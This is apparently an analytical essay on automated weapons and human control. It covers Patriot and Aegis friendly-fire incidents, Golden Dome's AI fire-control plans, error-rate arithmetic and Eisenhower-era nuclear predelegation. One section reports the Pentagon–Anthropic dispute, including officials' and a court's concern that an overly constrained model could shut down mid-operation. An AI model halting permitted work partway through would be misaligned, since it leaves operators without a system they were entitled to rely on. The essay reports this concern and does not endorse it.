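Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with an operator on the loop. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on his 35 years as an Army psychologist working with the system. An engineer told him that the builders had adapted the logic for the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, with hardly anything friendly in the way, whereas Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft.

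The Army first instructed Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which moved too fast for manual control. The Army was very pleased with the results. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about reliance on automatic mode, but by his account it had no effect.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the US Army's Patriot missile units fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot then fired at the battery and hit it.

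The first victim was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were far too broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, when only Iraq's mattered. The Tornado's IFF was not working, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio relayed through another battery.

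The crew had about a minute to decide and launched the missile themselves, in line with their rules of engagement. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they had little other information. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 about a week later, even though commanders had tried to put people back in control. After the loss of the Tornado, they had left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but with the batteries in automatic mode,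 a launcher would fire once it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile, found the jet instead and killed its pilot.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley judges that this took Patriot out of the fight, because a battery often cannot get permission from higher command before a ballistic missile lands. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

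Some arithmetic shows why so good a system shot down friends. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. The share of engagements directed at friendly aircraft is

*F × e ÷ (F × e + T)*

where *F* is the number of friendly flights, *e* is the chance that a battery shoots at any one of them, and *T* is the number of real threats that it engages. Two losses in 41,000 flights make *e* about 1 in 20,000, which sounds excellent. But with only nine real targets, 2 engagements out of 11, or 18 percent, were against friends. If there had been 100 friendly flights and the same nine missiles, the expected share would have been about 1 in 1,800.

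The calculation treats every flight as equally risky, which makes the system look safer than it is, because an aircraft with a dead transponder is in much more danger than the rest. It also does not separate flights that came near a battery from those that did not. Still, it explains how the same system can be safe over an empty ocean and dangerous near an airfield. The Defense Science Board blamed poor IFF and information sharing, as well as an operating method that was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control.

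More control helps only if the operators can use it. Hawley judges that an automated system run by a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to. Experiments on how readily people trust machines support this. Aegis crews have at least one advantage over the Patriot crews of 2003, because they can automate some steps and do others themselves. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points where an operator could influence it.

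### The Red Sea and USS Gettysburg

The longest recent test of naval air defence began when the Houthis started firing at ships in late 2023. Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer, told Ziezulewicz that American ships had fought far more engagements in a year than in the previous 50 years, and had "by and large" handled them correctly. As of January 2025, the Houthis had not hit an American warship. Public accounts of the fighting mostly describe people identifying contacts and ordering the shots, so the record is good evidence that trained crews can cope with this kind of attack, but weak evidence about Auto-Special.

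The officers Ziezulewicz interviewed were much more comfortable with missiles than with drones. A missile coming out of Yemen can be identified by its speed, and one officer said he would just shoot it down. Drones fly like aeroplanes, so what looks like a drone may be a friendly aircraft. A former destroyer captain said the remedy was to "hook and look", which means selecting the unknown track, checking it and querying it again. He found this hard with a couple of aircraft, and very, very hard with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones.

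The sensors also caused trouble. The radar or the crew could swap the tracks of a drone and a jet on the same bearing. Sand in the air produced false contacts that appeared to approach the ship at 780 knots and then vanished. The former captain warned that a crew who deleted such contacts all day might one day delete the track of a real missile. With loose firing criteria, an automatic system would waste missiles on sand, but with strict ones it might miss a real attack.

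On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

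The jets had taken off to counter Houthi drones and missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Link 16 had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The IFF equipment had been failing for weeks, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know it was out of order. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead also had faults. So the crew labelled a tanker jet returning to its carrier as a Houthi cruise missile.

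The captain made the decision to fire. Investigators judged it wrong on the information available to him, and the Navy removed him from command in January 2025. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also found that people throughout the chain of command had missed warning signs or kept quiet about them, and had relied too much on what the ship's technology showed. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. The Gettysburg had sailed with the rest of the force on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting.

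The process for stopping fire also failed. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the strike group's watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile launched within about a minute of the first, so even a prompt order might have come too late for that jet. But a five-minute delay would make a human on the loop useless against nearly any attack a warship faces.

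Automatic fire would probably have been worse if the criteria had relied on the crew's labels or on IFF replies, because both were wrong. Tight criteria based on speed and height might have spared a jet slowing down to land. Keeping a person in the loop did not make up for bad data, and the person had much the same data as the computer. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships besides the Gettysburg. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

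Friendly fire has continued in the region without involving a ship. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot ejected. The military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*), though the Pentagon avoided the term friendly fire. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) uses the term and attributes the finding to Central Command. Nothing that has been published suggests that an automatic system fired the shot. The case matters to a ship's captain because American forces were still mistaking their own aircraft for targets two years after the Gettysburg incident.

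### When automatic fire is defensible

Automatic fire is easiest to justify when a ship is on the open sea, expects fast, low missiles and has no friendly aircraft nearby. Hardly anything else moves like such a missile, and waiting for a person to decide may mean losing the ship. Any of these conditions can change within minutes, often without anyone in the combat centre mentioning it.

| Condition | Signs that it has lapsed |
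|---|---|
| Few friendly or civilian aircraft are near | A carrier begins launching or landing aircraft; the ship nears an airline route; planners give aircraft new tasks in mid-mission |
| The attacker's weapons look like nothing else in the sky | The enemy adds drones that fly at the height and speed of aeroplanes |
| Identification equipment and data links work | IFF or Link 16 drops out; tracks swap numbers; two ships label the same contact differently |
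| The criteria fit the local enemy | Officers are using a general list of the world's missiles, or have not revised the settings since the ship moved |
| The crew knows the setting and can stop it | Watch officers disagree about which mode is on; the ship has only just joined the force; nobody has practised a hold-fire order |

The Gettysburg failed on at least three of these before it fired. Equipment faults need the closest watch because they raise the risk to every friendly aircraft at once. A captain can see on a schedule that a carrier is about to recover its jets, but when IFF fails without warning, friendly aircraft simply appear as unidentified.

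At the first sign of trouble, it is better to narrow what the system may shoot at than to switch everything off, which would leave the ship as exposed as the Stark was. If IFF fails, the captain can leave only Phalanx in automatic mode, or limit automatic fire to targets at speeds and heights that no friendly aircraft would use. A proposal for automatic fire is incomplete unless it names the person who makes these changes and the reports that should prompt them.

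### Why nuclear weapons are different

Even if a computer can be trusted to defend a destroyer, it doesn't follow that a better computer could be trusted with nuclear weapons. One reason is the difference in *T*, from the formula used for Patriot. Conventional defences face real attacks often enough for *T* to be large. The Houthis, for example, tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times in little over a year. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack on the United States, so *T* has been zero, and any automatic nuclear launch up to now would have been a mistake, however rarely the computer erred.

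Armed forces also improved Patriot and Aegis by learning from mistakes made with them. The Army changed its training after 2003 and accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. The Navy rewrote software and started 15 training initiatives after the Gettysburg incident. A navy can survive one friendly-fire incident in 200 attacks and learn from it, but nobody can run a nuclear system through that many attacks to find its faults. Tests and simulations will leave out whatever their designers failed to imagine.

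A machine would also have to recognise different things in the two cases. A missile about to hit a ship is dangerous regardless of who fired it or why, so its speed and course are nearly enough to justify shooting it down. Before ordering nuclear retaliation, a president needs to know who attacked and whether they meant to, which radar cannot show.

A nuclear weapon fired in defence is closer to the naval case in its target, which may be the same incoming missile or aircraft, but it can destroy that target from farther away. The second F/A-18 survived because a conventional warhead has to come very near its target. Some American anti-aircraft missiles of the Cold War carried nuclear warheads. If one of those had missed by two plane-lengths, it would still have killed the crew, and it would have endangered the carrier they were trying to reach.

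## Letting machines intercept long-range missiles

Keeping a human in the loop is most expensive in boost-phase defence, because a system that gives an officer 30 seconds to veto each shot needs more than twice as many interceptors in orbit as one that fires without waiting. Automating the interceptors is risky because they would be shooting at other countries' rockets. Some of those countries have nuclear weapons, and nearly all large rocket launches are harmless. Automating interceptors still looks much safer than automating retaliation, because they carry no nuclear warheads.

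### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would look for a way to make nuclear missiles useless. The plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. The White House prepared the announcement in secret. SpaceNews reports that Robert McFarlane, a senior security aide, showed the speech to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, four days before Reagan gave it.

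A year later, nobody had settled who would give the order to fire. In April 1984, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned Keyworth and Robert Cooper, the head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, about this. A boost-phase defence would have so little time that a computer might have to decide. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision, and Keyworth replied that he certainly hadn't. Senator Joe Biden worried that a mistake could provoke a real Soviet attack. When Cooper suggested that technology might keep the president from making a mistake, Biden said he did not want Cooper running the programme. Cooper's suggestion would not have removed the risk, because the computer could also make mistakes.

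Computer scientists doubted that anyone could find those mistakes in time. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising SDI on its battle computers and published his reasons. He argued that programmers discover many of the errors in a large program only once it is in real use, and the first real use of this one would be a nuclear war. The designers would have to guess how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave, while Soviet engineers tried to make those guesses wrong. The battle would also end within minutes, too soon for anyone to repair a fault.

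Late that year an assistant professor at Berkeley circulated a petition among his fellow computer scientists. According to *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, it called SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise" and rejected as infeasible any defence reliable enough to protect the population from a Soviet first strike. A defence against one or two North Korean missiles could be useful without meeting that very demanding standard, but avoiding firing at the wrong rocket would be just as important.

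SDI's defenders replied that engineers already ran systems of this size. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at Bell Laboratories, cited the American telephone network. The comparison is too favourable to SDI, because telephone engineers had millions of calls a day to learn from. Even with that experience, AT&T's long-distance network collapsed for nine hours in January 1990, when a fault in new software made each switching computer crash its neighbours as it recovered.

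The Eastport group, a panel that advised SDI, recommended giving each cluster of weapons its own sensors and computers, so that the clusters could fight with little coordination. Engineers could then test one cluster and infer how the rest would perform. The design would also reduce the damage from a broken link or a lost satellite, but it would protect much less against a software error, because every cluster would run the same program.

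The programme later took decentralisation further with Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small interceptors that would orbit separately. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) notes that the Pentagon cancelled the plan in 1994. SDI never put a weapon into service, so nobody had to answer Tsongas's question.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

Donald Trump revived the idea in January 2025 by ordering a defence against missile attacks of every kind. The plan has since become more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, now gives priority to defending against a surprise strike on American leaders and an attack by a "rogue" state. The first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect existing sensors and weapons, and a second, due by 2035, would add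 new technology. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out Trump's whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein puts the cost of his programme at $185 billion over ten.

The orbiting interceptors are at an early stage. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first of four milestones in a prize competition, with ground tests that involved sending sensor data to interceptors and running spacecraft engines. *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026) names two of the companies. In flight tests beginning in 2027, each team must send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, and the Space Force will pay $126 million to every team that succeeds. Reaching a fixed point is much easier than hitting an accelerating missile. The money may also run short, because the Senate's majority leader has indicated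 that Congress is unlikely to pass the bill meant to supply the next $18 billion.

The programme's first two large tests, one of them in New Mexico in June, checked software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein's deputy said that the programme wanted to "learn where failure is".

Officials plan to use artificial intelligence heavily but have been vague about whether it would fire. Pentagon slides from August 2025, obtained by Defense One, mention an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" without explaining it. In Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, Marcia Holmes, a deputy director of Golden Dome, described AI that would sort data and quickly present options to decision-makers. That would leave a person in the loop. She also expected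 more autonomy to reduce staff numbers.

Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton spoke of moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and of cutting a crew of a dozen to two. Yet he said the software would recommend interceptions. If a person has to accept each recommendation, people are still in the loop. If the software fires unless somebody objects, two people have to notice errors that a dozen used to look for.

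Guetlein was more specific on 14 September 2026, saying that in peacetime the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" and that it can become more automated as the threat accelerates (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, but they want to know who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take by itself, and what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the change. They searched the contracts awarded so far and found neither a rule connecting sensors to weapons nor a test of one.

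Guetlein's plan also fits badly with his own priorities. A surprise attack on American leaders would come in what looked like peacetime, when the system would be waiting for a person to act. The ground-based interceptors in the first stage could wait a while, because they attack warheads that coast through space for many minutes. Interceptors in orbit would have to fire sooner to stop a surprise attack in boost phase, so they would have to be left in automatic mode on quiet days, when any rocket they detected would almost certainly be harmless.

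Whether AI could tell the difference is uncertain. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge*, by two defence analysts, points out that a model has to learn from examples and that suitable data on missile attacks may not exist. Engineers can create artificial data, but models trained on it tend to fail when conditions differ from their training data. The analysts recommend using AI as one component among several, so that a single wrong identification cannot decide the outcome. This is good advice, but there may be no time to consult a second source during boost phase.

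### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 missile defence became the Pentagon's favourite example in a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company whose model Claude the military was already using on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, but Anthropic refused to allow two: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

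There are conflicting accounts of a discussion between the Pentagon and Anthropic about missile defence. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) dates the discussion to January and describes the weapon as an intercontinental missile. Anthropic called the story about Amodei's answer "patently false" and said that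 every version of the contract it had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

Michael later confirmed part of Anthropic's account. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast in which he said the company had offered him an exception for his example, in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. It then offered another for drone swarms. Michael objected to negotiating exceptions at all, because he could not predict what the military would need over the next 20 years. The two sides seem to have agreed about missile defence but disagreed about who would decide future cases.

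Michael did not use the term boost phase, but a window of 90 seconds is about right for it. He argued that a human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at, and that automatic fire would carry little risk because it would happen in space against "something that's trying to get you". There are no airliners in space, but the difficult question is whether the rocket is aimed at anybody, and Michael assumed that it is.

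Anthropic's position contains a tension too. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. If so, an exception for missile defence is odd, because the system might have to fire without approval. Anthropic could reply that shooting at a missile endangers fewer people than shooting at soldiers, but that is close to Michael's own argument. None of these accounts explains what a general-purpose language model would do during the 90 seconds that faster and simpler software could not.

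Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that no company would dictate the terms on which the Pentagon made operational decisions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). In his statement, Amodei accepts that military decisions belong to the department, but not that Anthropic must supply a product for uses it considers unsafe. In March Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws, cutting it off from defence work.

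Anthropic sued and has won one case and lost the other. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

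The judges worried that a system would fail to act and Amodei that it would act wrongly, and a weapon has to avoid both failures. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers argued that AI models are so enormous and "opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. That would make both failures harder to avoid. The lawyers meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it applies equally to the rival models whose makers accepted the Pentagon's terms. Parnas thought that SDI's software would be impossible to test properly, even though engineers could read its code.

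### What a mistaken interception costs

A mistaken interception would most likely hit a satellite launcher or a test missile. Countries other than the United States launch roughly 100 rockets into orbit each year, a few of them carrying astronauts. In the first minute or two, a satellite launcher can look much like a long-range missile. Governments usually announce launches beforehand, and Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile tests, so a defence could be programmed to ignore most of these rockets. But an attacker could then announce a launch to try to get a missile past the defence.

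The Pentagon could measure part of this risk by running the system with its weapons disconnected. Suppose the system monitored 300 launches a year, including American ones, for five years and never ordered a shot. Those 1,500 launches without a mistake would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. At that rate, the system would shoot down one foreign launch every five years. At 1 in 20,000, roughly the rate at which Patriot shot at friendly flights in 2003, it would shoot down one every 200 years. Five years of testing without a mistake would not be enough to distinguish between these two error rates.

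Wasting an interceptor matters less. The American Physical Society's estimates imply that each one costs roughly $20 million to $30 million, which is cheap if there is any real chance of saving a city. But each wasted shot also leaves a gap in the defence, and an adversary who knew what triggered the system could open gaps deliberately with cheap rockets. There would be few interceptors to spare. Lamb's abstract *The "Golden Dome"* estimates that defending against ten solid-fuel missiles launched together would take 40,000 interceptors, even with only one assigned to each missile.

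At worst, another country could mistake the interception for the start of a war. Officers in Moscow who detected a small rocket firing in orbit might not know whether it was heading for a missile or for one of Russia's early-warning satellites, which would be a sensible first target in a nuclear strike. If the interceptor hit a Russian test missile, Russia would also have lost a weapon to an American attack over or near its own territory.

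All this has to be compared with the harm from letting a real warhead through. Let *p* be the probability that a launch is an attack, *k* the chance that an interceptor stops it, *W* the harm the warhead would do and *M* the expected harm from a mistaken interception. Firing is better than holding fire when

*p ÷ (1 − p) > M ÷ (k × W)*

Suppose the warhead would kill 500,000 people and the interceptor works half the time, so that *k × W* is 250,000 lives. If the only cost of a mistake is a spacecraft with three astronauts aboard, it makes sense to fire even when the chance of an attack is 1 in 80,000. Now suppose that a mistake also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. *M* becomes about 100,000 lives, and the defence should hold fire unless the chance of an attack is at least 29 percent. The astronauts' deaths barely change this threshold, which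 depends mostly on how likely a mistake is to start a war, a probability nobody knows.

It is probably not the same number for every country, so a single rule for all launches would be a poor one.

| Launch detected | If the defence fires by mistake | If it wrongly holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| One or two rockets from North Korea | A lost satellite or test missile, and a crisis with a state that has a small nuclear arsenal | One or two cities |
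| One rocket from Russia or China | Possibly dead astronauts, and a crisis with a state that could destroy the United States | One or more cities, if the launch was an accident or unauthorised |
| Hundreds of missiles from Russia or China | Unlikely to arise from real rockets, but a sensor fault could fire many interceptors at nothing | Little difference, because most of the missiles would get through anyway |

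The strongest case for considering automatic fire is against North Korean missiles. Even then, it would be risky without good intelligence, because North Korea also launches satellites on rockets that share technology with its missiles. A lone rocket from Russia or China is much more likely to be a test or a satellite launch than an attack, and the consequences of a mistake would be far worse. For those launches, a human veto is worth the extra interceptors it requires. If the government will not pay for them, it is better not to fire at the rocket and to try to hit any warhead later in its flight.

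### How rivals might respond

The argument for automatic defence is that its mistakes are limited. An interceptor that hits the wrong rocket does not destroy a city, and the government that fired it can apologise, pay compensation and switch the system off. A defence that works also gives the president less reason to hurry. Gopalaswamy and Dant cite Israel's civil defence command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds with no human involved, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. This is an encouraging example of rules written in advance, but a false interception would destroy another country's rocket, which is more serious than sending people into shelters for a few minutes.

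Critics of missile defence worry more about what rivals would do before any shot is fired. Imagine that a country has 300 missiles and faces an American first strike that could destroy 270 of them, backed by a defence that could stop 30. The defence makes little difference if the country launches all 300 before the strike lands, but it could stop all 30 survivors if the country waits. Its leaders could avoid this by launching on warning, by letting commanders fire without a fresh order or by automating retaliation. Each of these makes an accidental nuclear war more likely, with the United States as the target.

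They could also build more missiles, hide them better or add decoys, none of which shortens anyone's time to decide. So far there is clearer evidence for this kind of response than for launching sooner. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone as answers to American missile defences, and both are meant to go around them. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning, but China would have reason to do that even without Golden Dome, because accurate American missiles threaten its silos.

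Rivals may also copy the interceptors or prepare to attack them. In October 2026 a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, reportedly fired a weapon at a missile launched from Earth. Novelly (2026), in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, writes that it is unclear whether the test succeeded and that such a weapon might also work against satellites. Weapons like this take years to develop, so the test is weak evidence that China is responding to Golden Dome. But if both countries put interceptors in orbit, each could use them to destroy some of the other's interceptors and open a gap in its defence, and each would have a reason to shoot first.

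Most of this pressure comes from having the defence, whether a person or a machine fires it. A Chinese planner working out how many warheads would get through needs to know the number of interceptors, and has little reason to care whether an American officer approves each shot. A human veto would make the United States less likely to shoot down a crew of astronauts, but it would not make China feel that its nuclear forces were any safer. Guetlein's plan to increase automation as a threat grows could even add to the danger. If China or Russia noticed the change during a crisis, they might conclude that the United States was preparing to strike first and wanted its defence ready for their retaliation.

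## Giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons

Golden Dome's interceptors are meant to destroy missiles without a nuclear explosion, but many American anti-aircraft missiles of the 1950s carried nuclear warheads because engineers could not make them accurate enough to rely on. President Dwight Eisenhower then let air-defence commanders fire these weapons without asking him, and later extended the permission to other kinds of attack. Declassified papers make this the best-documented case of predelegation. They also show that Eisenhower found it hard to state exactly when a commander could use a nuclear weapon.

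### What Eisenhower authorised

In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended that nuclear warheads become the main armament of American air defence, because they could destroy a bomber from hundreds of metres away. The panel also wanted the military to have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", since an attack might leave no time to get the president's permission. It expected little harm on the ground, because the warheads were small and would explode high up. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) reports that the Air Force was confident enough of the weapons' safety to have five officers stand in the Nevada desert in 1957 while a Genie, a nuclear rocket carried by fighters, exploded 18,000 feet (5.5 km) above them.

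Eisenhower signed the air-defence authorisation in April 1956. It was supposed to be secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences, told a magazine that he could use any weapon he had against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". He added that his staff would probably be on the phone to people when the weapon went off.

Lack of time was a weaker argument for predelegation than it seemed. The headline on Partridge's interview gave the warning time for a sneak attack as two hours. A fighter pilot closing on a bomber could not have telephoned the White House, but in two hours a president could have authorised the use of nuclear weapons once, for the whole battle. Predelegation was a precaution in case the president could not be found or the telephone lines failed.

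In May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines for a much broader authorisation, and officials spent more than two years turning them into instructions for particular commanders. The recipients included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, sets out the attacks that the instructions covered. The National Security Archive has also published a summary that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for President Lyndon Johnson in 1964. Together they give roughly these rules:

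| Attack | What a commander could do without a new order | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approaching the United States | Destroy them with nuclear air-defence weapons | No duty to consult |
| A submarine about to launch missiles at the United States | Destroy it on the high seas | No duty to consult, according to Bundy |
| A major attack, nuclear or conventional, on a major American force abroad | Use nuclear weapons on the attacking forces, but not on Soviet territory | The president is out of reach, or a catastrophic defeat is too close to wait |
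| A nuclear attack on the United States | Retaliate against the country responsible | Nobody can reach the president or a successor, and the attack is confirmed |

Bundy's rule about submarines was hard for a commander to apply, because a submarine about to launch its missiles looks much like one on patrol. The rule about forces abroad delegated the most authority. If Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a conventional attack.

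The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that, at a meeting in December 1958, Eisenhower worried about how a commander would react if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. The commander might suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the force. Eisenhower also mentioned the Panay, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want turned into a major war. His officials answered that the paper in front of him only set out principles, and that each commander's own instructions would deal with such cases.

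The final wording, as quoted by the National Security Archive (2001), permitted a nuclear response only to attacks on "major" forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". That rules out a nuclear response to an attack like the one on the Panay. The carrier case is less clear, because a carrier might well count as a major force, but two torpedo hits would not show what the attacker intended.

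Other limits were clearer. The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or a successor. Commanders could not pass it down, for example to the general in charge of one army in Europe, without specific presidential approval. Eisenhower thought giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven senior officers to read the instructions. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the version for Strategic Air Command, told its commander to make sure nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

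The weakest point was how a commander would know that the condition for retaliation had been met. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Atlantic commander had to use every available means to find out whether an attack had happened, and plan those means beforehand. Once he established that communications were impossible, he could assume an attack on the United States. Censors blacked out much of the surrounding text, which may have contained further tests. The legible text allowed him to take silence from Washington as evidence of a nuclear attack, although equipment failure or sabotage could also cause it.

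The Atlantic commander also had to warn any bomber crews he sent to retaliate that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. If communications came back an hour later and the attack turned out to be imaginary, there was some chance of undoing the order. Missiles, which were starting to replace the bombers, could not be recalled after launch.

### What later presidents did with it

Days after John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, Bundy warned him that a commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place anyway. Johnson approved essentially the same instructions in March 1964, then denied during that year's election campaign that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

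Johnson narrowed the instructions in October 1968. For nearly ten years before that, the plans had called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or cut him off. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, or if only the Soviet Union was responsible. The new version allowed a limited response, treated the two countries separately and required a conventional reply to a conventional attack.

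Predelegation for air defence lasted much longer, until 1992 according to Knight-Boyle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had tried to restrain it during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when they ordered air-defence forces around Florida to use only conventional warheads unless events elsewhere pointed to a general attack. General John Gerhart, who then ran the air defences, objected that he would need the most destructive weapons available if Soviet bombers came from Cuba. He also pointed out that most units with the Nike-Hercules, the Army's main long-range anti-aircraft missile, had no conventional warheads.

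A general in the Joint Chiefs' war room asked whether this was true, and for the most part it was. Thirty-four sites had two conventional warheads each, and the rest of the force was nuclear. The Army had sent the Florida battalion 72 missiles with conventional warheads, so the restriction could work there. Near most other American cities, an order to hold back the nuclear weapons would have been close to an order not to defend the city. To be able to withdraw advance authority, a government also has to buy a conventional weapon that can do the same job.

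### Nuclear interceptors against missiles

Ballistic missiles left defenders minutes instead of hours to respond. Safeguard, the American system whose logic Patriot's builders later borrowed, used two types of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan carried a warhead of about 5 megatons and would have intercepted incoming warheads above the atmosphere. Sprint carried a warhead of a few kilotons and was a last resort against any that got past Spartan. It accelerated at about 100 g and would have reached its target within about 15 seconds of launch.

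Nobody could have approved each Sprint launch in that time. An officer could have allowed the system to begin the battle, and computers would then have assigned interceptors to targets. A president, or a commander with authority from the president, could still have made the decision to go nuclear by releasing the warheads once at the start, because land-based missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive. An attack from submarines close to the coast would have left much less time.

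Safeguard defended missile silos in North Dakota and became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House of Representatives voted to shut it down the next day. Safeguard had only 100 interceptors, and the heat and radiation from their nuclear explosions could have blinded the radars guiding the rest. Later American interceptors destroy warheads by colliding with them, so they don't need a nuclear explosion.

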